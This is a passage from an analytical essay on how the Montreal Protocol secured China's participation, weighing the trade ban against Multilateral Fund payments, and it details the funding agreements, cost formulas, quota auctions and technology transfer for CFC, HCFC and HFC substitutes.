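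Barrett's evidence that the threat of a trade ban worked is that members never had to carry it out, as in the models, where a successful threat goes unused. But members would also never have imposed the ban if every country had its own reasons for joining, or joined for the money. The closest thing to a test came in the 1990s, when Russia warned that it would miss its deadlines. By Barrett's account, the other members responded with an implied threat to restrict its trade, and the threat worked. But Russia also received aid for its phase-out from the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, so even this case involved both incentives.

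### What the ratification records show

Before economists asked which incentive worked, they asked whether the treaty had changed anything. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) looked at how far countries had cut CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits could have had much effect. If each government was cutting only as much as it wanted to, richer countries should have made larger cuts, because they could afford more ozone protection. Murdoch and Sandler found a positive and nearly linear relationship between national income and cuts. In a working-paper version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch attributed most of the variation in cuts to income and two measures of national "taste", meaning how much a country values protection. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with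 countries acting separately, each in its own interest.

The study covers years before the fund existed, so it offers only indirect evidence about payments to China. If willingness to cut rose with income, a country as poor as China was in 1987 would have done little without some inducement, whether money or a threat.

Even that inference depends on disputed data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that Murdoch and Sandler had relied largely on estimates used to fill gaps in the data, and that these overstated the cuts compared with what governments had reported to the United Nations. The method of filling the gaps may also have produced the relationship with income. Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that policymakers had these estimates, from the World Resources Institute, an American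 research group, at the time. They added that stockpiles could distort the UN figures for major producers. This is a fair defence of using the estimates to study what governments believed when they acted, but a much weaker defence of using them to measure how far emissions fell. The smooth relationship between income and cuts is not a reliable basis for further conclusions.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation between countries. Contrary to Murdoch and Sandler, they found that the treaty had a real effect. But that effect could have come from payments, trade bans or both.

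Ratification is closer to the question about China. In *Why Cooperate*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) modelled each country's choice to ratify with a correlated probit. A probit estimates how a country's characteristics change the probability that it ratifies, and the correlated version also allows that choice to depend on other countries' choices. They rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying. This is consistent with China's behaviour before 1991, which looked more like bargaining over terms than hoping others would do the work.

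Beron and colleagues also found little evidence that countries were more likely to ratify once their main trading partners had done so, and concluded that most nations acted without regard to what others did. This fits poorly with the trade-ban explanation, because a ban costs an outsider more when its customers and suppliers are members.

There are several reasons not to apply this result to China. A country's largest trading partners overall may not be the ones that buy its refrigerators or sell it CFCs. A government that expects nearly every country to join will fear the ban before its partners have ratified. And the probit gives each decision one row of data, so China counts for as much as the Maldives, which had no CFC industry to protect and no power to hold up the treaty. China may well have paid attention to other countries even if most nations did not. The ministries' trade worries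 are better evidence about China than an average over many countries with much less at stake.

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) uses the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, which hold more information than whether they ratified it. The model is a game in which governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. Ratifications speed up if one country's joining makes membership more valuable to others, and slow down if it makes staying out more attractive. Wagner uses the dates to estimate the direction and strength of this effect, then changes parts of the model to explore possible reasons for it.

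This design is well suited to testing the theory of trade threats, which predicts that ratifications should speed up because a ban costs non-members more as membership grows. A fund should also speed them up if each rich country that joins becomes another donor. Governments might also follow one another because they are reassured that rivals will bear the same costs. An estimate of how much countries influenced one another can show whether they were free riding or were more likely to ratify when others did, but separating the effect of trade from that of money requires something else in the data that distinguishes the two.

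More recently, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries ratified Montreal amendments faster when they had opened up their trade. Trading nations may have more to lose from staying out, but governments that open their economies may also be readier to join treaties in general. In a related draft, Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo studied regional trade agreements, some of which include provisions on the Montreal Protocol. Countries often use less of the controlled chemicals than the treaty allows. That margin shrank after trade agreements without such provisions, and the provisions prevented this. The finding concerns compliance by existing members, and the trade agreements are separate from the treaty's own trade ban. It still supports the broader idea that market access affects what governments do about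 these gases.

The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares the 2016 Kigali Amendment with the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements. It uses a synthetic control, which compares each participating country with a weighted average of non-participants chosen to match its earlier emissions. It finds no detectable effect of the climate agreements on participants' emissions, but a sharp fall in participants' HFCs after the Kigali Amendment. It argues that the results differ because members of the ozone treaty can withhold trade from a single country that defects, whereas members of a climate agreement can respond only by polluting more themselves, which hurts everybody.

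The striking contrast is only weak evidence that the trade ban itself had an effect. The ban on HFC trade does not start until 2033. The amendment also came with access to the Multilateral Fund, which the climate agreements lack, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two incentives. Some of the largest participants also had other reasons to cut. The European Union had been reducing HFCs under its own law since 2015, and although the method adjusts for earlier trends, it may not fully adjust for a law whose limits tighten year by year.

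None of these studies separates the effect of the fund from that of the trade ban. Doing so would require countries affected by only one of them. Rich countries faced the ban without receiving money, but they differ from China in too many other ways. Developing countries that joined before the fund existed may have expected one. A more promising comparison is between developing countries just above and just below the treaty's consumption limit of 0.3 kilograms per head, since only those below it had access to the money. But few countries were near the limit, a government could cross it on purpose, and China was far below it.

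For China, the participation condition is more useful than any estimate from the statistics because it shows what to measure, which is how much of the phase-out cost the fund paid. If the fund paid close to the full cost, money alone could have been enough, and a trade loss was needed only to the extent that China doubted the donors would pay. If the fund paid much less, something else must have made up the difference.

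## Payment records: what China was paid and on what terms

The Multilateral Fund has approved about $1.4 billion for China, a little under a third of the $4.49 billion it had approved for all developing countries by 2025. The China figure is an estimate made by adding up the main agreements.

### The main agreements

In its early years the fund approved projects factory by factory. By May 1997 it had allocated almost $150 million to China, or 26 per cent of its project money, according to *International Environment*, a US government report on the treaty. In November 1997 the World Bank approved a single project for $350 million, according to its *CN ODS IV Phase Out PRJ*. The project ran until 2013 and covered most of the industries that made or used CFCs and halons.

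As part of the project, the Executive Committee agreed in March 1999 to pay $150 million over ten years to close every CFC factory in China, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). UNEP's *A contribution to avert* reports that China shut five of its six remaining CFC plants in July 2007, and that output fell to 550 tonnes a year from an earlier 55,000. CFC and halon production ended nearly three years ahead of schedule, according to World Bank (2013).

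The fund has made separate payments to factories that make HCFCs and factories that use them. IISD (2011), a Canadian research institute, reported that the committee approved $265 million in July 2011 to reduce use. The committee later added $5 million for firms that use HCFCs as solvents, and the Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* sets out the terms for the combined $270 million. In December 2016 the committee approved another $500 million to reduce use, according to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018).

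The 2013 deal to end HCFC production provided for up to $385 million. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel cites the clause of the agreement that sets this maximum. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* gives the same figure, but UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives it as up to $380 million. By May 2026 the committee had approved only $162 million.

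| What the money was for | Agreed | Sum | Amount of gas | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early projects | 1991 to May 1997 | Almost $150 million | Varied | Varied |
| Most CFC and halon industries | 1997 | $350 million | Over 100,000 tonnes of production and 110,000 of use | 2010 |
| CFC factories (part of the $350 million) | 1999 | $150 million | About 55,000 tonnes a year | 2010 |
| HCFC use, first stage | 2011 | $270 million | 3,386 ODP tonnes | 2015 |
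| HCFC production, first stage | 2013 | $95 million | 2,912 ODP tonnes a year | 2015 |
| HCFC use, second stage | 2016 | $500 million | 11,080 ODP tonnes a year | 2025 |
| HCFC production, second stage | After March 2018 | $67 million | 16,745 ODP tonnes a year | 2025 |

The tonnages for the large 1997 project are results that World Bank (2014) reports. The tonnages in the last three rows are the cuts the treaty required of China over each period.

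Excluding the CFC factories, which the 1997 project already covers, the sums total $1.43 billion, or 32 per cent of the fund's approvals. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the list omits plans that other agencies ran, such as one for the tobacco industry, and most of the agencies' fees, which the fund's total includes. The main reason it could be lower is that the 1997 project may have absorbed some earlier grants.

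China accounted for a larger share of the ozone-depleting substances phased out than of the money paid. In 2018 a Chinese vice-minister, Zhao Yingmin, said that the country had phased out 280,000 tonnes, half the total for all developing countries, according to China Services Info's *China phases out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances* (2018). If that is right, the fund has paid less per tonne in China than elsewhere.

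### Approved, disbursed and passed on

Money can take years to reach a factory after the committee approves it. By 2025 the Multilateral Fund had disbursed $3.90 billion of the $4.49 billion approved. The share not yet disbursed was much larger in the 1990s. The fund had approved $1.04 billion by November 1999, but the agencies had disbursed only $434 million by the end of 1998.

Money for China also passes through several institutions. Under the World Bank's *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* (1997), the Bank holds donors' contributions as a trustee and grants them to the Chinese government, which then pays the firms. In the Bank's first HCFC project in China, worth $168 million, the Bank had disbursed over 96 per cent of the grant by early 2018, but the office of China's environment ministry that manages the money had passed on only 66 per cent to the firms. Saying that China had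 received $168 million by then could be nearly accurate for the government but overstate what the firms had received by about half.

### How the committee sets a sum

The funding calculation for a project to reduce use starts with a tonnage. For HCFCs, China and the committee agreed on a starting point of 18,865 ODP tonnes of yearly use. Each funded project reduces the amount that still qualifies for funding, so China cannot claim for the same tonne twice or for growth above the starting point.

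The agency running the project then estimates the incremental cost. The committee caps its funding with cost-effectiveness ceilings, set in dollars per kilogram of gas. A firm whose costs exceed the ceiling has to get the rest of the money elsewhere. In its 2026 estimates, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel used guideline rates of $7.83 for rigid polyurethane foam and $15.21 for industrial and commercial refrigeration, and filled some gaps with its own figures.

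The fund does not pay for the part of a firm that belongs to owners in developed countries. If a Japanese company owns 40 per cent of a Chinese factory, only 60 per cent of the cost qualifies. The panel didn't have ownership figures for every factory, so it took 15 per cent off the total for manufacturing. In short:

payment = kilograms of gas × dollars per kilogram × (1 − foreign-owned share)

The agencies' fees, which average 9.6 per cent, come on top.

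For room air conditioners, for example, the panel priced China's remaining use in two ways. About 13,900 tonnes still qualify for payment. At the guideline rate of $7.15 a kilogram, they would cost $99.7 million, or $84.7 million after the deduction for foreign ownership. At $4.74 a kilogram, the average the committee has paid China in this industry, they would cost $66.1 million, or $56.2 million after the deduction. The choice of rate therefore changes the cost after the deduction by $28.5 million in this industry alone.

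The committee negotiates the rate for each of China's plans case by case, and it has paid China much less per kilogram than other countries. Its past rate for industrial and commercial refrigeration averaged $6.97 a kilogram in China and $14.57 in the other countries the panel studied. Large factories explain part of the difference, since a big production line costs less to convert per kilogram it uses. Donors also had more reason to bargain hard over a plan worth tens of millions of dollars than over a small one.

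In the 1999 negotiations, a subgroup made up of Brazil, Canada, China, India, Italy and the United States proposed the $150 million deal for China's CFC factories, so China helped to draft the offer made to it. That year the committee also set up a working group on China's plan to stop using ozone-depleting solvents, and the US representative took the lead in writing an agreement. The representative was to discuss the draft with other donors before sending it to Beijing, and the group planned to settle the sum in Paris the following January.

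India made its own deal later that year, for $82 million over ten years. It covered India's CFC production and eventually its HCFC production too. China's deal covered only CFCs, so China was free to negotiate over HCFC factories in 2013. Committee members later had a proposal to pay India for ending HCFC production removed from the fund's business plan.

In 2018 the committee was considering China's request for $210 million to cut HCFC production up to 2025. It approved $67 million for that stage, less than a third of the request.

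### What remains to be paid for HCFCs

In May 2026 the panel estimated that the fund would need between $451 million and $573 million for HCFCs in all developing countries in 2027–2029, and another $83 million to $96 million in 2030–2032. Most of this is for China. Only three Chinese industries still have HCFC use that qualifies for funding: room air conditioning, industrial and commercial refrigeration, and servicing of existing equipment.

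At past rates, ending that use would cost about $334 million with agency fees, or $308 million after the deduction for foreign ownership. At the guideline rates, the same calculation gives about $443 million. The planned last stage for Chinese production adds $47 million, so the total still to be paid to China is between $355 million and $490 million.

Even the lower figure may be too high. The panel noted that the committee had approved the second stage of China's plan for HCFC use at a lower level than the first. "Level" must mean the price per kilogram, since the total sum nearly doubled. The sums and tonnages in the table work out to about $80 per ODP kilogram for the first stage and $45 for the second, though the two stages covered different mixes of gases. The panel considered using the second-stage rates for its estimate and said the effect would have been very large, but it wanted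 guidance from governments first.

### The conditions for payment

The committee pays in tranches, each of which depends on what China did with the last. Under the 2012 agreement on HCFC use, China has to meet these conditions at least eight weeks before the meeting that will consider a tranche:

- National use has stayed within the agreed limit in every year since the agreement began, and an independent check has confirmed it.
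- A working system of licences and quotas controls imports, production and exports.
- Inspectors have checked a random sample of at least 5 per cent of the production lines converted that year. The sample must account for at least a tenth of the gas that the industry gave up.
- China has reported on its progress, spent more than 20 per cent of the previous tranche and submitted a plan for the next period.

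If China misses a limit, it loses its right to the next tranche. The committee may restore the money on a new timetable once China has caught up, and it may deduct a fixed amount for every ODP kilogram over the limit. Once the committee has ruled on a failure, it cannot withhold later tranches because of it. China must return any money left over at the end. If a factory switches to a cheaper technology than planned, the total funding falls by the amount saved.

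These penalties were weaker in the first stage than they look, because much of the money came early. The schedule provided $127 million of the $270 million in 2011 and another $33 million in 2012, so the committee was due to approve 59 per cent of the money before China's first HCFC limit took effect in 2013. Factories needed early funding because they must buy new equipment before they can stop using the old gas, but this schedule left less than half of the first-stage money to withhold if China broke a limit. The prospect of later stages, which turned out to be worth much more, probably gave China a stronger reason to comply.

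The checks also have a weakness, because the agreement made the World Bank responsible for verifying China's national limit while the Bank ran the foam project and earned fees from it. The Bank appointed outside consultants to verify production, which helps, but an agency that wants more projects has some interest in its current ones succeeding.

According to UNEP, the 2013 production deal added two conditions. First, the fund reduces later payments by any interest earned on the money in Chinese government accounts, which can hold large sums while factories work towards their targets. Second, factories that take money to stop making HCFCs may not switch to making them as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. HCFC-22, for example, is used to make Teflon. The treaty doesn't limit feedstock, because the process that uses it destroys nearly all of the gas. Without the second condition,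 a factory could have taken compensation for closing and kept making the same gas to sell as feedstock.

Donors faced no comparable penalties. By November 1999 they still owed $124 million of the $983 million they had pledged for 1991–1998. Chinese officials told Zhao in the interviews described earlier that they wanted to phase out the chemicals ahead of the deadlines, partly because they feared donors would stop paying once interest in the treaty faded. When the fund ran short in 1994, China offered to take its own money later so that other countries could be paid. China could wait for its money, but it also had the most to lose if the fund failed.

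### Quotas and bids

China's first attempts to use the money went badly. In 1996 its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94 per cent above the target in its national plan, and its use was 65 per cent above target. The targets were voluntary, so China had not broken the treaty. Zhao and Ortolano blame inexperienced staff, weak regulations and the exclusion of local environmental bureaus, which normally enforced China's pollution rules. More than 1,000 small foam makers received no money from the fund, and many had never heard of it.

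Since 1995, the fund had also let governments agree on one sum for a whole industry instead of applying for each factory separately. A government could divide up the money itself, as long as the industry met yearly targets. China used this method first for halons, in 1998, and then for CFC production and other industries.

The government combined the money with quotas. It set a national limit on CFC production, divided it among the factories and reduced it each year. A factory could sell its quota to another producer or to the government. The factories that could close most cheaply therefore had a reason to close first, and those that stayed open could not simply increase production to take over their customers.

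For halons, the government also held an auction every year. Each participating factory named a price per ODP kilogram for closing some or all of its production. Officials accepted the cheapest offers first until that year's money ran out, and paid each winner the price it had asked for.

Zhao and Ortolano are too optimistic in arguing that competition led factories to bid close to their true costs. Winners in this kind of auction receive their own bids, so a factory can gain by bidding above its cost. Suppose two factories each make a million ODP kilograms, and one could close for 10 yuan a kilogram and the other for 14. The government could close both with 24 million yuan. But if the cheaper factory guesses that its rival will bid 14, it can bid 13 and still come first. The government then has 11 million yuan left and can close only part of the second factory. Bidding limits overcharging,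 especially when there are many factories, but does not prevent it. It also does not reduce the donors' bill, because the committee has already fixed the sum for the industry.

Even so, by 1999 halon production and use were each about 44 per cent below their 1995–1997 average. CFC use was about 17 per cent below the limit that took effect that year, and CFC production was just under it. Zhao and Ortolano credit much of the fall to quotas and bidding. But local bureaus had begun to enforce the rules in 1997, and the treaty's first binding CFC limit was approaching, so the auctions were not the only cause.

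The government paid HCFC producers a fixed rate per kilogram instead of asking for bids. In the first stage, it signed closure contracts for nine production lines or plants and quota-reduction contracts with 12 firms. Five of the 28 producers closed permanently. The government also gave grants to 60 foam makers and planned to ban HCFCs in parts of the foam industry, which would force the remaining firms there to convert at their own expense.

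### What a tonne cost

The Chinese government estimated that ending HCFC production would prevent emissions equal to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The $385 million ceiling works out to 4.8 cents a tonne. If the committee approves only the $47 million now planned for the last stage, the total will be about $209 million, or 2.6 cents a tonne.

Both figures leave out what donors pay Chinese factories to stop using HCFCs, which is a large part of the cost. Much of what these factories use is the same gas. So far $770 million has been approved for ending use, and another $308 million to $443 million is still to come. Including this money raises the cost to between 18 and 20 cents a tonne, with production at its ceiling.

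The estimate of the benefit is also generous. It implies a saving of about 1,860 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of HCFC, which is roughly the warming effect of HCFC-22 itself. So it seems to leave out the warming caused by the replacement gas, which matters most where factories switched to HFCs.

Ozone protection costs more with HCFCs than it did with CFCs. Closing China's CFC factories cost about $2.70 per kilogram of yearly output. Closing its HCFC factories would cost only 89 cents per kilogram at the funding ceiling. But a kilogram of HCFC does much less damage to the ozone layer, so the cost is about $13 per kilogram when output is weighted by ozone-depleting potential (ODP), nearly five times as much as for CFCs.

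### Would the factories have closed anyway?

The 2013 deal paid China to close idle surplus capacity as well as working plants. By 2018 the first stage had cut HCFC production by 58,864 tonnes and closed plants able to make almost 110,000 tonnes a year. Much of the difference was idle capacity, and closing it did not reduce current emissions.

China has also stayed well below its limits. Its HCFC production in 2015 was 85 per cent of the permitted amount. In 2024 it made 11,432 ODP tonnes, about 60 per cent of the 18,929 the treaty allowed. China may therefore have been paid to give up production it no longer wanted.

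China may have been paid to stop using some gas that its factories never used. Zhao and Ortolano report that before 1997 Chinese industrial ministries had an incentive to overstate how much their factories used, because higher figures qualified them for more money. The environmental agency could not check the figures until local bureaus began collecting their own. Nobody has established how much the ministries exaggerated, but the early grants are the most doubtful.

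There are good replies to each point. Dismantling an idle plant stops it from restarting when prices rise. Restarting was a real danger in China, where investigators later found illegal production of CFC-11. Production would also fall below the limit if the programme was working, since the government was cutting quotas and paying factories to close. It would be stronger evidence of overpayment if production had fallen that far before the payments began, but CFC production exceeded China's targets by a wide margin until the government adopted the new system.

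The fund also seems to have paid less than the full cost of the later closures. The World Bank's plan for the second HCFC stage put the cost of its foam and production projects at $573 million, with $352 million (61 per cent) to come from the fund and the rest from the firms. The fund approved $67 million for production instead of the $210 million requested, which would cut its share to about 36 per cent if the costs stayed the same. Some of the firms' spending would have gone on better equipment that they wanted anyway, so the fund's share of the true incremental cost was higher, but the firms probably still bore part of it. If so, the payment (s) in the participation condition was smaller than the cost (c), and something besides the money was keeping China in compliance.

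It is harder to decide which closures would have happened anyway. Once China had joined the treaty, it was legally bound to close these factories whether or not it was paid for each one, so by that standard almost none of the closures were extra. But the ministries had agreed to accept the limits only if aid came with them, and in 1996 the government repeated that it would comply provided that "sufficient funds are made available". If it meant this, the grants paid for China's acceptance of the limits as a whole, and it makes little sense to ask what each grant added.

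The HCFC payments could be worthwhile for donors even if most of the closures would have happened without them. The payments came to 20 cents for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, and the fund values each tonne at $40. If 99 per cent of the reduction would have happened anyway, each tonne avoided because of the payments would cost $20. Donors could therefore overpay for individual factories and still have good reason to make the deal. This calculation relies on China's estimate of the benefit and counts gains to the whole world, not just to the donors.

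## Industry case studies: what technology China obtained

To give up CFCs, refrigerator factories had to learn to use substitutes, and chemical companies had to learn to make them. Foreign companies were usually willing to sell developing countries the equipment and designs for using substitutes, but were much less willing to sell the processes for making them, because the buyer would become a competitor.

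### What Article 10A promises

Article 10A is the London promise to take every practicable step to transfer "the best available, environmentally safe substitutes" and related technologies "under fair and most favourable conditions" (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Article 10A*). It sets no price and names no body to judge whether an offer is fair. The steps must be consistent with the programmes the fund supports, so in practice the promise covers roughly what the fund will pay for.

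UNEP's *Some Language for consideration by the Parties regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), a draft that its head circulated two days before the meeting, had a second paragraph about developing countries' obligation to meet the control schedule. The final Article 10A has no such paragraph, and Article 5 links their obligations to the technology instead.

At a press conference during the meeting, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, complained that rich countries only had to "try hard" to transfer technology, while poor ones had to meet their deadlines whether or not they received it (Alberts 1992, *Technology Transfer and Its Role in International Environmental Law*). She was right about the rich countries but overstated the danger to poor ones, because Article 5 offers them protection.

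Alberts also describes an exchange between India and DuPont in London. India wanted to be able to make the full range of substitute gases. DuPont replied that the Indian market was too small to justify a factory and that the company kept strict control of its own technology.

### What the fund buys

The current rules for HFC projects, set out in UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), cover much the same costs as the fund's original list, plus the safe introduction of flammable gases. Manufacturers can claim for patents, designs and royalties only "when necessary and cost-effective".

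The usual funding ceiling is $13.76 per kilogram of gas for household refrigerators, $13.60 for home air conditioners and $9.00 for polyurethane foam. The ceiling covers both patent licence fees and equipment, so a higher fee leaves less money for equipment.

The fund has seldom paid for a licence as a separate item. One exception in China was tobacco. Cigarette makers there used CFC-11 to puff up dried leaves, and another company held patents on the best-known replacement, which used dry ice. China asked for licence fees of $100,000 to $120,000 per machine, and the committee approved money for the licences as part of a plan for the whole industry.

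Such payments were rare for several reasons. Companies had not filed patents in every developing country, and some patents had expired before the factories converted. The committee also preferred cheap, proven technology to the newest. In other cases the patent holder sold the machine or the gas and included the cost of the patent in the price, so counting licence payments understates how much the fund spent on patented technology. Even when the fund did pay for a licence, it bought permission only for particular factories to use the technology, and the patents stayed with their owners.

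### Refrigerators

A typical refrigerator of the 1980s contained two CFCs, one as the refrigerant and the other in the insulating foam. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed an agreement with China in 1989 to help remove them, according to Berkeley Lab (1999), an American government laboratory that worked on a later phase of the project. China had not yet joined the treaty, and the Multilateral Fund did not yet exist.

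Over the next six years the partners researched substitutes, built prototypes, and ran safety and field tests. According to Energy Foundation China (2006), the fund contributed $3.5 million to the demonstration, paid in June 1993 and March 1995. Haier, an appliance maker in Qingdao, produced the first prototype. Berkeley Lab describes a prototype 40 per cent more efficient than before.

The efficiency gain needed separate funding, because the Multilateral Fund pays to replace the gas and generally avoids paying for a better product. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) gave a $9.6 million grant to a follow-on project, which raised another $31.3 million from other sources. The project trained refrigerator and compressor makers, helped them convert production lines, and introduced efficiency standards and labels. Chinese engineers took long courses in refrigerator design at the University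 of Maryland, according to a United Nations account of the project. This training may have been worth more to China than the equipment, because engineers could also use it to design later models.

Under the 1989 agreement, China could get American help with research and prototypes without joining the treaty. This is evidence against the view that it had to join to get technology. It did have to join to get money from the fund to convert its dozens of factories.

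The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) worked with Haier from 1995. CGTN's *China's story of eliminating Freon* (2019) credits UNIDO with more than 50 projects in China, involving over 30 companies. Jiang Feng, president of the China Household Electrical Appliances Association, told CGTN that UNIDO had brought "new ideas and more advanced technologies", helped with applications to the fund and arranged study tours abroad.

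These accounts come from organizations with a stake in the projects. CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster, and UNIDO wrote the case studies of conversions at Aucma, Huari and Jiaxipera, which made freezers, refrigerators and compressors. The agencies earn fees from projects and choose which factories to write about. The partners picked Haier for the quality of its existing products and its commitment to the work, so its success is weak evidence of what an average factory could do with the same help.

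The agencies' figures need checking too. UNDP's *Bigger Plans for the Stronger Ozone Protection* (2016) credits the agency's projects with removing 8,450 tonnes of HCFCs from industrial and commercial refrigeration, and with helping to cut China's HCFC consumption to 2,617.7 tonnes by 2015. The second figure is far too low to be the national total, so UNDP probably meant one industry. The report also doesn't estimate how much gas the factories would have stopped using without UNDP's help.

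Refrigerator makers replaced CFCs with either HFC-134a or isobutane, a cheap and widely available hydrocarbon. China's plan for 2025–2030 bans HFCs in new household refrigerators and freezers from 2026, according to Refindustry, a trade publication. So this industry can now do without HFC-134a, the gas that caused the most bitter patent dispute.

### Foam and room air conditioners

Many foam makers have had to convert twice. They first switched from CFC-11 to HCFC-141b, which CHEAA describes as formerly a key gas for the foam in refrigerators and electric water heaters. China's plan bans production of HCFC-141b for controlled uses from January 2026, so they have had to replace it too.

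A foam project could also fail after the fund had paid for the licence. A German manufacturer had patented a way to make flexible foam with liquid carbon dioxide, and the fund allowed $50,000 per machine for the licence. Even with a licence, many factories had trouble running the process reliably. When the committee reviewed projects in several countries, it found that a large share of the factories had fallen back on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, and it stopped approving new projects that used the process.

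The main candidates to replace HCFC-22 in room air conditioners were propane and HFC-32. Propane has little effect on the climate but burns easily. Haier developed propane models, and Wang Lei, a vice-president of CHEAA, expected the gas to play "a crucial role".

Most of the industry chose HFC-32, which is now in almost all home air conditioners sold in China, according to CHEAA. Patents were less of an obstacle here because the Japanese company Daikin offered all manufacturers free access to 93 of its patents on using HFC-32 in 2015. Developing countries had wanted this kind of release in 1990, but Daikin chose to do it on its own. Daikin sells both air conditioners and refrigerants, so it stood to gain if HFC-32 became the standard.

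HFC-32 may stay in use longer than HCFC-141b did. Its warming effect is about 675 times that of carbon dioxide, which is below the limit of 750 that China plans for most new room air conditioners from 2029.

In *Remarks by Mr James George at the Coordination Meeting*, George (2025), UNDP's deputy representative in China, said that manufacturers of industrial and commercial refrigeration still had to choose alternatives to the gases with the strongest warming effect, reduce the cost of those alternatives and persuade customers to buy the new equipment. By contrast, he expected the solvent industry to stop using its last ozone-depleting chemicals in 2026.

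### The dispute over HFC-134a

HFC-134a was the main substitute for CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, and at first a few Western companies controlled its production. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that big chemical firms such as DuPont and Britain's ICI helped shape governments' positions in the ozone talks. These firms were also well placed to sell the substitutes. A company that supported controls because it expected to sell HFC-134a had no reason to help others make it.

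India's experience is the best documented. *A case of myopia?*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that a multinational quoted one Indian company $25 million for the technology to make HFC-134a, although estimates put its real cost at $8 million at most. Other sellers wanted a majority stake in a joint venture or a promise not to export. The article doesn't name the companies or the source of the lower estimate, and a seller's price will naturally include something for the business it expects to lose. The demand for export limits is more revealing because it suggests that the sellers cared more about keeping competitors out of their markets than about the fee.

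Down To Earth's *The gas game* adds that the fund refused to pay for royalties and patents, which pushed developing countries towards HCFCs, but the fund's official list of costs has included patents from the start. Both accounts can be partly right, because when the committee paid countries to close CFC plants, it based the sum mainly on the revenue the factories would lose, so there was no separate payment for a licence to make something else. India could also apply for money to develop its own process, but only if it agreed never to ask for technology transfer money in that industry, even if the research failed.

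Indian companies eventually made the gas. Two of them, SRF and Navin Fluorine, helped fund research at a state institute in Hyderabad. IFC's *SRF 2022 Loan*, a disclosure by the World Bank's private-sector arm, describes SRF as the only Indian company that makes HFC-134a and HFC-32, and as using its own technology for both.

CEEW, an Indian research institute, concludes that patents have not historically stopped developing countries from expanding production, partly because many expire during the extra years the treaty allows. Down To Earth, a magazine, cites a World Bank study that found patents on HFC-134a lasting beyond 2010, when developing countries had to stop making CFCs. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so one filed in 1985 would have expired in 2005, which fits CEEW's account, while one filed in 1992 would have lasted until 2012, which fits the magazine's. Even a patent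 with five years left was a serious obstacle for a company trying to enter the market in 2000.

The argument resumed over HFOs, a newer group of refrigerants with very little warming effect. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Resolving the IPR Issue During HFC Phase-Down* (2016) objected that two companies held most of the patents. China was in a better position this time because its own institutes were filing patents, though far fewer. By September 2015, the Xi'an Modern Chemistry Research Institute had seven on HFO-1234yf, a gas for car air conditioners, compared with 163 for the American company Honeywell.

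### How China came to make its own

The 1999 deal to close China's CFC factories gave China a way around the licensing problem. China had considerable freedom over how to spend the $150 million, and it put some of the money it received from the fund into developing an HFC-134a plant. This supports the suggestion that its negotiators had expected all along to buy technology with the fund's money. The $25 million quoted in India would have been a sixth of China's deal but almost a third of India's $82 million.

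China also had advantages that did not come from the fund. Refrigerant makers need fluorspar, a mineral that China mines. *A case of myopia?* reports that Indian producers imported theirs and paid a duty of $50 a tonne. The head of India's refrigerant makers' association told the magazine that China's growing share of HCFC-22 exports had badly hurt Indian sales.

China made about 86 per cent of the world's HCFCs for controlled uses in 2024, or 11,432 of 13,281 ODP tonnes, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Secretariat* (2026). Developed countries' combined figure was slightly below zero because the treaty subtracts the HCFCs they destroy from those they make. These totals exclude HCFCs made for use as feedstock.

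Developing countries made 90 per cent of the world's HFCs in 2024, weighted by warming effect. The United States made 8 per cent and Japan 1 per cent. China's share must be somewhat below 90 per cent, since India also makes HFCs, but China is generally agreed to be the largest producer. The EIA calls it the leading maker of both the gases and the equipment that uses them. China's HFC production quotas for 2026 total 797,845 tonnes, about five times its HCFC quotas.

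### Did the treaty produce the substitutes?

Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, used patents and scientific articles to show that research on substitutes for CFCs increased substantially after governments signed the treaty in 1987. The increase was relative to research on molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone, so it can't be explained by chemists inventing more of everything. This suggests that the treaty prompted research on substitutes. If they had already been available in 1987, the treaty would have done little to lower the cost of giving up CFCs.

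According to the published summary of *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, almost all the science and innovation on CFC substitutes came after the treaty. In the journal version, Dugoua (2025) contrasts this with game theory's prediction that countries reach agreements only when costs are already low. She argues that an early agreement can itself lower costs and make stricter limits possible later.

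The comparison is a good answer to the objection that patents were rising anyway, but it is less able to separate the treaty's effect from that of other events that affected only the substitutes. DuPont had resumed its research in 1986, the year before the treaty, when companies could already see controls coming. National laws and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole also gave companies reasons to look for alternatives. Patents don't show who could afford to use an invention, so the study explains why substitutes existed but not how China got them.

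### Cheaper compliance or a market China would have entered anyway?

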